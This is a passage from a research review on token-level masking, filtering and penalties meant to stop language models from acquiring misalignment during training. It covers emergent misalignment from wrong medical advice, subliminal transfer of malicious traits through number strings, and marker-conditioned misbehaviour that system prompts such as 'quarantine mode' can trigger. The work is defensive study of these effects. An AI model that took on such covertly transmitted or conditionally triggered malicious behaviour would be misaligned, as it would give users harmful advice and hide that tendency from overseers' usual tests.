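In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the training tokens behind broad misbehavior. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a LoRA adapter that another team had trained on 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. They set aside 200 examples for testing and scored all 409,330 answer tokens in the other 6,849.

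The adapter's update $\Delta\theta$ can be added to the original weights $\theta_0$ at any strength $\lambda$:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\Delta\theta$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the aligned model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the misaligned one. The attribution score of a token is the change in its log-probability when the adapter is switched on fully:

$$s = \log p_{\theta(1)}(y) - \log p_{\theta(0)}(y)$$

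If the adapter raises the probability of "completely" from 0.05 to 0.40, for example, the score is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. Pang and colleagues used the same formula in Token Cleaning, but they kept the tokens with high scores. Masud and Parvez mask those tokens because their fine-tuned model has the behavior they want to avoid.

They also computed a score with the adapter at a quarter of its strength. That score approximates the slope at $\lambda = 0$, which is the inner product of the token's gradient with the whole update, $\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta_0}(y), \Delta\theta \rangle$. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.81.

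Neither score refers to harm, so the dataset's ordinary phrasing can score high too, as in Token Cleaning. A method that Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) does include the misbehavior. They scored whole training examples by estimating how a measure of harmful answers, $\phi$, would change if example $m$ had slightly more weight $w_m$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

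Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. TAME uses the entire update in place of the gradient of $\phi$. This takes little compute, since it needs only forward passes, but it can't separate what made the model harmful from everything else it learned. It would help to subtract the scores of a second adapter trained on correct answers to the same questions. Suitable data exists, since Rao, Gong and colleagues note in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that the medical dataset originally came with both correct and incorrect answers.

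The scores are concentrated in a small share of tokens. In Llama, the top 1% of tokens account for 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% for 32.4%, and the top 10% for 50.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Masud and Parvez analyzed in the same way, the top 5% account for 31.2%.

Some concentration is inevitable. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so no token can score more than its surprisal before fine-tuning. A token with a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 can score up to 4.6. Since much of any text is predictable, most of a harmless adapter's score would probably also come from a minority of tokens. The 32% figure therefore shows that a mask could be selective, but it isn't a sign of misalignment.

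### Certainty words and medical words

To see what the high-scoring tokens have in common, Masud and Parvez sorted all tokens with word lists. One list has 50 medical terms, such as "dose" and "insulin". Another has about 90 words for register, meaning how certain the advice sounds, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "only", "unnecessary", "usually" and "any". The remaining tokens are function words, such as "the", and a large group called "other".

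In Llama, medical terms make up 2.9% of all tokens but account for only 0.44% of the score within the top 1%. Register words make up 5.3% of tokens and account for 12.9% of that score. Qwen shows a similar pattern, with medical terms underrepresented by a factor of 5.1 and register words overrepresented by a factor of 2.6. Masud and Parvez suggest that the harmful signal lies more in how confidently the flawed advice is worded than in its medical vocabulary.

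Register words are overrepresented among the high-scoring tokens, but about 87% of the score in Llama's top 1% belongs to function words and to words on neither list. The paper therefore overstates the result when it says that register words dominate the high-scoring tokens.

A low score for medical terms also doesn't mean that content matters little. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the medical data in which a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect eligibility to donate blood. The answer claims that starting the routine and taking any supplements "immediately disqualifies you", and recommends avoiding both for at least six months. "Blood" and "supplements" come from the question and would appear in a correct answer too. The false claim is in "any", "immediately", "disqualifies" and "six months",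 and of these only "any" is on the register list.

Many words on the register list are usually content tokens by the substitution test from the first section. Examples include "not", "avoid", "healthy" and "unnecessary", which is one of the highest-scoring words.

Register words might also score high simply because they are less predictable. The attribution score has a rank correlation of 0.68 with surprisal in the original model, partly because the score has an upper limit. To control for this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and compared tokens only within each group. The table shows how overrepresented register words are among the highest-scoring 1%, where 1 means their usual share.

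| Surprisal group | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most predictable) | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 (least predictable) | 2.02 | 1.59 |

The median is 1.86 for Llama and 1.10 for Qwen, so Masud and Parvez limit their claim about certainty to Llama. The medians may slightly understate the result for Qwen, because predictable tokens can only have tiny scores. The last two groups therefore matter most, and Qwen still has 1.59 there. But when Masud and Parvez also subtract each answer's average score, Qwen's median falls to 0.77, while Llama's is still 1.49. The finding seems reasonably solid for Llama and doubtful for Qwen.

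### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

Masud and Parvez then tested whether the scores matter in training. They fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the flawed medical answers, using scores from the larger model of the same family. They trained on every answer token in one run, masked a random 40% in another, and masked the 40% with the highest scores in a third. GPT-4o graded 100 answers to each of the eight questions, none of which is about medicine.

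| Training | Llama, misaligned | Llama, coherence | Qwen, misaligned | Qwen, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 87.9 | 0.0% | 89.4 |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 73.8 | 4.5% | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 75.2 | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 87.4 | 0.1% | 91.6 |

The top mask nearly eliminates the misalignment, while the random mask does not reduce it. For Llama, the 95% interval for the misalignment rate is 3.0% to 14.9% after full training and 0.0% to 1.1% with the top mask. The reductions the paper reports, 23-fold for Llama and 36-fold for Qwen, are much less certain. With the top mask, only one of Qwen's 800 answers was misaligned, so a second would have cut the reduction from 36-fold to 18-fold.

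An advantage of this design is that every run uses the same text. In other studies, the datasets being compared often differ in more than the property of interest. For example, Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model, which then resisted being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

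However, each condition had only one training run, so the intervals cover variation among questions and sampled answers but not among training runs. Qwen's misalignment was higher with the random mask than with full training, which gives some idea of how much these rates can vary. By comparison, Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter they tested.

The rates also depend on how the answers are graded. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues show in *Position* (2026) that the misalignment rate for the same set of answers can be 3.7% or 12.9%, depending on the grading model and on whether a score exactly at a threshold counts. This makes it hard to compare 8.6% with rates from other papers. Comparisons within TAME are less affected, because all answers had the same grader and the same rule.

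The eight standard questions miss some kinds of misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviors separately. The standard questions tracked the overall change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. After training on one set of math data, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, yet deception had risen about 31% of the way to its maximum. A rate of 0.4% therefore doesn't establish that the masked model is honest.

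The misbehavior may also depend on a cue. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of good and bad recipes seemed fine on general questions but gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned something related to the bad recipes, such as a fishing trip. An equivalent test for TAME would add a medical detail to the eight questions.

### What the masked model failed to learn

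A model that learned nothing from the flawed answers would also pass the test. To check for this, Masud and Parvez measured perplexity on the 200 answers they had set aside. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the flawed text less well. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Register | Other | Function | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 7.1 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0 | 11.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
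| Top 40% masked | 29.4 | 25.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Compared with the random mask, the top mask multiplies perplexity by 3.7 on register words, 2.1 on other words, 1.4 on function words and 1.3 on medical terms. The factors for Qwen are 4.0, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.6. Masud and Parvez conclude that the masked model learned the medical content without the tone of certainty.

The table doesn't quite support this. Medical terms are easy to predict from the question, so their perplexity would be fairly low even in a model that had learned none of the false advice. The "other" group probably contains most of the verbs and numbers that make the advice wrong, and its perplexity doubled. The comparison also lacks the original model's perplexity before fine-tuning, which would show how much the masked model had learned. The masked model's alignment score of 93.5 and coherence score of 87.4 are close to the original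 model's 95.2 and 87.9. The most direct check would be to ask the masked model medical questions and count the bad answers.

The random mask is also a weak control for the amount of training. It removes the same number of tokens as the top mask, but the top mask removes more of the loss because tokens with high scores tend to have high surprisal. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and leave a surprisal-matched mask to later work. For each token in the top mask, such a mask would instead remove one that is equally surprising to the original model but has a lower attribution score.

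If the matched mask also brought misalignment down to about 0.4%, the amount of loss removed would explain the result. Developers could then use the previous section's simpler masks, which are based on low probability, without first training a misaligned model to compute scores. If misalignment stayed near 8%, the attribution score would have to contain information that surprisal does not. Paulo and colleagues' results make the second outcome somewhat more likely, since an example's loss poorly predicted its influence on misalignment. But they compared whole examples, and tokens may behave differently.

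Even the second outcome would not settle what role certainty plays. Fine-tuning did little to raise the probability of a token with high surprisal and a low score, such as an arbitrary detail, so masking that token removes little that the model would have learned. The matched comparison would therefore show that masking what a model would otherwise learn prevents the model from learning it. This is useful as a defense but doesn't identify the harmful part.

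One could test certainty itself by masking only the register words and comparing the result with masking equally surprising words from the "other" group. The existing experiment can't replace this test because register words are 5.3% of all tokens, so they make up at most 13% of a 40% mask.

### Wrong answers in the same style

Other experiments vary the content while holding the style roughly constant. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports. The model wrote these answers itself, under instructions to answer falsely in a plain style without hedging or disclaimers. The correct answers in the control condition followed the same style rules. The researchers then had the model rewrite its answers several times to make them more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels.

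In one trivia example, a user asks where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The mildest wrong answer is Madrid, a middling one is London, and the worst places the tower "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". The Madrid and London answers differ in a single content token and sound equally confident.

Misalignment rose with the level of error. In math, 4% of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. The correlation between misalignment and how strongly the model disbelieved the training answers was above 0.8 in all four subjects. Tone alone is unlikely to explain this, because the instructions specified the same confident tone at every level. However, the style may still have varied somewhat, since repeated rewriting can change more than the facts.

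The study also gives some support to the idea of unwarranted certainty. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. The three traits that increased most after training were overconfidence, dishonesty and a willingness to manipulate others. The same traits appeared in the training text, where they also increased with the level of error.

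The two findings are compatible if overconfidence depends on the facts as well as the wording. "You would go to Paris" sounds exactly as certain as "you would go to Madrid", but only the second is overconfident, because it is false. No single token is overconfident on its own. Masking confident words might still remove the overconfidence, since a hedged false claim is less overconfident, but correcting the false claims would also remove it.

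In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false fact at a time in two ways. They generated one dataset with a prompt that told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. They generated the other with a prompt describing a world in which the outcome was true. They removed both prompts before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, although both taught the model to state the same falsehood.

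The more the model's internal activity still favored the true fact after training, the more misaligned the model was (a correlation of 0.96 for the first kind of dataset). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that training a model to assert what it doesn't believe causes the harm. If so, the same token could be harmful for a model that has learned the fact and nearly harmless for one that hasn't, so a fixed list of harmful tokens would not work.

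### Other properties of the training text

Paulo and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest that neither overconfidence nor error is enough to explain which examples cause misalignment. A model trained on all of their bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

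An example's influence correlated moderately with a model's ratings of how overconfident and how wrong the example was. Selecting training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they found no convincing explanation of what makes an example harmful.

They also found that 5% of the examples, chosen at random, caused about as much misalignment as the full dataset. This explains why TAME's random mask made no difference. The dataset is so repetitive that losing 40% of its tokens hardly matters. If nearly every example can misalign a model, removing examples is a poor defense, but the top mask can remove the same kind of token from all of them.

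The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote flawed advice as short computer programs and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, by an average of 52.5%. They argue that misalignment spreads mostly to questions that resemble the training data, and the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions farther from the training data, as measured inside the original model, tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning (average rank correlation −0.73).

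Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, reports a related finding that misalignment transfers more to prompts that share a task with the training data than to prompts that share its topic. Misalignment from medical advice data would therefore transfer more to advice about another subject than to a different task about medicine. This may be another reason medical terms scored low in TAME, since they mark the topic, while the advice-giving phrases mark the task.

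The best evidence that style alone can cause broad misalignment comes from reinforcement learning. Masud and Parvez cite *Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg et al., 2026), in which rewarding harmless stylistic properties, such as poor rhetorical appeals, produced broad misalignment. They see this as independent support for a signal in expression instead of content. The result supports their view, but only indirectly, because a poor appeal is arguably a flaw in the argument as well as in its style. Models trained by reinforcement learning also write their own answers, so a reward for one property can change others.

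Training on odd but harmless opinions can also cause some misalignment. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. The training data contained no dangerous advice, and a preference can't be false the way a medical claim can. The rate is similar to those in TAME's two full training runs, though the models and graders differ. Some of the misalignment in TAME might therefore come from training on unusual text of any kind. Masking the tokens that changed most would also remove this effect, whatever their tone.

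### Less misbehavior or less learning

Whether the masked models still give bad medical advice matters for another reason. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a behavior usually spreads to other subjects in proportion to how well the model learned it in training. They fine-tuned five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject, then measured how often the behavior appeared there and elsewhere. The two rates approximately follow

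$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution. The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behavior spreads.

When training could change all layers, a single line fitted all five models well for each pair of subjects. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the line explained 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, training length or strength of regularization (methods that keep weight changes small) mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training subject.

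Prediction for a new model is less reliable. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. One clear exception was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which had a slope of 0.16 for unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

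Mukherjee and colleagues did not test token masks, but a mask, like a lower learning rate, leaves the same parameters open to training. If masking has the same effect as the settings they tested, TAME's masked models only moved down the line and would also give bad medical advice less often. That would be a good outcome if the advice is unwanted, but a poor one for a developer who wants to keep most of what a dataset teaches and remove a side effect. Showing that a mask can do this would require masked models well below the line, with little misbehavior elsewhere for the amount they learned.

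When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time, unsafe advice spread less if those layers were near the end of the network. For spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The last three layers had the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

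If both lines have an invented intercept of −1 and a model gives unsafe advice in 90% of its answers about medicine, the steeper line predicts unsafe advice in 42% of answers about the other subject, and the flatter one predicts 30%. The lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%, below which the flatter one predicts more unsafe advice. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' observation that late layers reduce the spread only once a model has learned the behavior well.

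Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, flattery was about as common in other subjects as in the training subject. They suggest that flattery generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. Since flattery is largely a matter of style, late-layer training may give developers little control over the kind of trait they would most like to edit separately from content.

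## What token masks can remove and what gets past them

A mask can only remove what developers can find in the training text. Knowledge of a subject is the easiest to mask because it shows in the vocabulary. The overconfident medical advice in the previous section was harder to mask because finding its tokens required a model that had already become misaligned. Some traits pass from one model to another through text in which a reader would find nothing to mask.

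### Filtering medical text out of pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning a subject during pretraining. The practical aim is to remove dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, but small models learn too little about these for a difference to show, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

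To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. One model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical descriptions. They discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it unusually strongly (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spreads to neighboring tokens that activate at least one medical feature. In "insert the catheter", this step should label the whole phrase, not just "catheter".

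Running this procedure on all the pretraining text would have cost too much, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. A word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, and often only the words after it show which meaning is intended. The classifier therefore combines two small models, one that reads from left to right and one from right to left. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 means it found every medical token and flagged no others.

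A classifier for whole documents scored higher, at 0.941, but it made a worse filter because web pages mix subjects. One page about growing vegetables in water mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove only the medical words. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text.

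The best-known result is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown from token filtering in the largest model. This means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks, because Rathi and Radford presumably had to extend their fitted line beyond the data to get it. If training data grows in proportion to model size, as it roughly does in compute-efficient training, their largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as their smallest. The matching unfiltered model would then be smaller than any they trained.

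Measuring models by loss also favors methods that act on the loss directly, because a model that never trained on medical words as targets will give them low probability, whatever it has learned about them. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. In free-form answers, they used medical words but almost never correctly. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

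### Masking a token or replacing it

The token filter has two versions. Loss masking gives a medical token a weight of 0 in the loss but leaves it in the text, while removal also replaces it with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. The 7,000-fold figure is for removal.

A token masked from the loss can still affect what the model learns from the words that follow. If a filter masks only "ibuprofen" in "She took ibuprofen and could walk again by evening", the word still helps the model predict "could walk again", so training rewards the model for learning what the drug does. Removing the word prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

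Rathi and Radford measured the effect by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject. For the largest model, document filtering required 1.5 times as many relearning tokens as RMU, and masking required 3 times as many. Removal, which replaces the tokens, required 13 times as many, or about four times as many as masking.

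After identical refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained with those tokens masked refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse medical questions without knowing medicine, because refusal only requires it to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

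Developers who use such a filter need to know which subject they want to remove and have a classifier that recognizes it in context. They don't have to list the facts, and the labels can be fairly coarse. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting token classifier filtered only slightly worse. Random errors did more damage, but developers can compensate with a stricter threshold if they accept losing more useful text.

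This kind of classifier finds tokens about a subject, which aren't always the tokens that teach a model to do something with it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the classifier may miss some influential tokens. The problem is likely to be worse for abilities without a distinctive vocabulary, such as persuasion.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter fails wherever its labels are wrong. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that tolerates labeling errors. They also intervened during pretraining, but their mask selects which weights each text updates, not which tokens the model learns from. In one experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology.

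Shilov and colleagues update only the reserved weights when training on articles labeled as biology. For a tenth of the other articles, they switch off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They train the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The advantage is that unlabeled text about the unwanted subject also tends to update the reserved weights, because those weights already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After the reserved weights were removed, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.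 With a data filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share that leaked also fell as models grew, although the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

An experiment on Wikipedia compared the reserved-weights method with two filters. One filter dropped biology articles, and the other also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general text, the reserved-weights method produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. The method used about 5% extra compute.

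A few biology tokens with enormous losses can raise the average while most stay easy to predict, so a higher average loss doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deleting weights might produce this pattern by making certain words almost impossible for the model to output. Shilov and colleagues therefore adjusted how likely the model was overall to output each vocabulary item after deletion, which restores words that had become too unlikely in general. They then plotted the loss of every biology token and found that the whole distribution had shifted toward moderately higher values, with no long tail of extreme ones. The same check would be useful for masks in fine-tuning. Masud and Parvez, for example, reported only average perplexities for groups of words.

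When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, their own model and the one trained with the stricter filter each needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million, and the RMU model needed 13 million. Their method therefore resists relearning no better than strict filtering, but it keeps more knowledge of related subjects. Neither this study nor Rathi and Radford's compares reserved weights with token filtering. With reserved weights, developers still have to choose the subject before pretraining, but the method works even if they miss a good part of the text about it.

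### A marker the model reads but never writes

Developers sometimes want to keep training data that contains an unwanted behavior, because the same examples also teach something useful. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a behavior depend on a marker that they could leave out when the model is in use. They intervened in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their marker was an invented word, added to the vocabulary as a single new token, so it had no earlier associations.

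The researchers trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about the marker, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. In the synthetic documents, AI systems misbehave when the marker is present and behave well otherwise. After general training as an assistant, the model went through SFT on 18,447 conversations with risky medical, financial and sports advice, all with the marker in the system prompt. The researchers prepared five versions of this data, one with the original answers and one each with answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English and verse.

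Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. On six tests of broader misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The German and other styles still carried over to unmarked prompts. The method therefore does the opposite of a mask on certainty words, since it restrains the content of the advice and lets the style spread.

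Throughout midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues masked the marker by giving a loss weight of 0 to every position where it was the next token. By the gradient formula in the first section, ordinary training raises the marker's logit wherever the marker is the next token and lowers it everywhere else. The mask removes the increases and leaves the decreases. The marker stays in the input, so the model still learns what kind of text follows it.

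To test the mask, O'Brien and colleagues trained a second model with the same data, vocabulary and settings but no mask. The two models behaved equally well before they were fine-tuned on risky advice. Afterward, the masked model was "markedly safer" on prompts without the marker. O'Brien and colleagues call the reason for this safety difference poorly understood. The two models adopted the styles about equally, and the masked one kept slightly more of its general abilities.

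The difference must come from midtraining. In the later stages, the loss covers only the assistant's answers, which never contain the marker, so the mask has no effect there. One possible explanation is that a model trained to predict the marker has to infer from other text that the special mode is active. It might then treat a request for advice as a sign of that mode even when the marker is absent. A first test would be to compare how much probability the two models give the marker in ordinary conversations.

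Chance may also have affected the result, because the comparison uses one midtraining run with the mask and one without. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the main run with newly sampled documents, the rates were 26% and 19% instead of 21% and 17%.

The behavior tied to the marker also appears without it. The next table shows how the masked model behaved when a system prompt described a similar situation without the marker.

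| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The marker's written form contains the word "quarantine", but the model receives the marker as one new token. The instructions for generating the documents also banned the ordinary word. The model apparently learned the connection from the documents' descriptions of the marker's purpose. With the marker itself in the prompt, misbehavior rose to about the level of the model without midtraining, so the behavior had become conditional but had not been removed.

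Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that skips the midtraining and, during fine-tuning, adds an instruction to the system prompts telling the model to give harmful advice. It led to less risky advice than the marker and about the same amount of broader misbehavior. The marker method also did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion.

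This approach requires developers to know which training data contains the behavior, so they can add the marker there, and to have a general description of the behavior for the documents. They don't need to know which tokens teach the behavior. The mask covers only the marker, which is easy to find because the developers added it.

### A preference hidden in number strings

None of these methods helps if the training data looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in SFT. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt stating that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. One continuation begins "486, 281, 819". They then deleted the system prompt,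 filtered out visible traces of it, and trained a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of the answers.

The student named owls in 30.7% of its answers about favorite animals, up from 1.1% before training. When the teacher's system prompt instead called for subtly harmful behavior, the training data again contained only numbers, but 29.55% of the student's answers to open questions were malicious, compared with none before training.

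Liu and colleagues trace the effect to a preference gap. For a request $p$ and a number string $r$, it is

$$G(p,r) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{P(r \mid b, p)}{P(r \mid n_k, p)}$$

where $b$ is the biased system prompt, such as the one about owls, and $n_1$ to $n_K$ are neutral ones. The gap is positive if the string is more likely under the biased prompt than under neutral ones. It resembles the attribution score in the previous section, but it compares one model under different prompts, not a model before and after training.

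For strings that the teacher writes under the biased prompt, the expected gap equals the KL divergence of the biased distribution from each neutral distribution, averaged over the neutral prompts. KL divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so any system prompt that changes the teacher's choice of numbers leaves a positive gap on average, although single strings can have a negative one.

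The gap is a sum over tokens, so Liu and colleagues could check which parts of the string contribute most to it. On average, the five tokens with the largest contributions accounted for 71% of the total in strings from the malicious teacher and 67% in strings from the owl-loving one. Five tokens are roughly an eighth of a string, since the strings were about 39 tokens long. These shares don't account for the sign of each contribution, so the biased prompt may have made some of the five tokens less likely.

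Such concentration suggests that a small mask could block much of the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, weakened the transfer by masking the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Training on those positions alone preserved the transfer.

But no reader could find these tokens by looking for style. Replacing "281" with "284" changes no fact, so the number passes the substitution test for a style token, but so does every other number in the string. None of them sets a tone, format or persona. The five tokens differ from the others in how their probabilities change under the biased prompt, and this depends on which model computes the probabilities.

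Experiments with different teachers support this. For each teacher, the Qwen student trained on the 10,000 of 40,000 strings that had the largest gap by its own probabilities.

| Teacher of the Qwen student | Owl answers | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.0% |

If the numbers contained a readable code for owls, it shouldn't matter so much which model wrote them. Llama and Gemma students also acquired less of each trait from other models than from models of the same kind, although the Llama student barely acquired the malicious trait from any teacher.

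To compute the gap, developers have to know the trait, write a system prompt that produces it, and use a model close to the teacher. Even then, the gap poorly predicts the effect of a single example. Its correlation with an example's effect in one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. For large groups of examples over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. When Liu and colleagues divided the malicious teacher's strings into six groups by gap, training on the lowest group produced no malicious answers. But training on the second-highest group produced 41% malicious answers, compared with 36% for the highest.

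### Limiting drift without choosing tokens

Because the effect builds up over many examples, Liu and colleagues train on every token as usual and limit how far the model can move toward the trait. They measure this movement with a fixed set of questions and answers. The set for owls has ten questions about favorite animals, with "Owl" and four other animals as possible answers. Before training, they record how the biased and neutral system prompts change the probabilities of these answers, which gives a direction for the trait. The drift $\delta$ is how far the student, with its default system prompt, has since moved in that direction. The full loss adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$:

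$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta - h)^2 + \max(0,\ -h - \delta)^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between $-h$ and $h$, so training is ordinary SFT. Outside that range, the penalty pushes the model back toward it.

The penalty cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, while accuracy on the number task stayed at 99.9%. The rate of malicious answers varied considerably among the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.25 points. Owl answers fell from 30.7% to 1.7%. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which restrains all changes and not just those toward the trait, lowered malicious answers to 3.57%, but accuracy on the number task fell by 12 points.

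These results may overstate how well the penalty would work on new questions. At least one of the ten questions used to measure drift toward owls is also in the test of animal preferences. Several of the five questions in the malicious set, such as one about earning money quickly, closely resemble test questions.

It is also unclear whether the exact direction matters. In separate runs, ordinary SFT produced 15.4% owl answers, and the penalty reduced this to 2.0%. A penalty on an unrelated direction left the rate at 13.0%. But when Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels used to construct the direction, the rate still fell to 2.6%. Keeping the model's answers about animals roughly unchanged may be enough to lower the rate.

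Developers who use this penalty need to name the trait in advance and write questions that reveal it, but they don't have to find the relevant tokens or know the teacher's exact system prompt, since questions and prompts with different wording worked about as well. A version for both owls and malicious answers suppressed both, but a trait that nobody thought to measure would get past the penalty.

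For unknown traits, choosing a teacher from a different model family looks more promising than any mask, because the Qwen student acquired little from the Llama and Gemma teachers. However, Liu and colleagues also cite a study that found transfer between families when the training data consisted of agents' actions, so this protection is incomplete.

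## Why refusal training can change little beyond the opening words

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they usually apply the loss to the whole refusal, but the training mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment and argues that it underlies several known weaknesses of aligned models.

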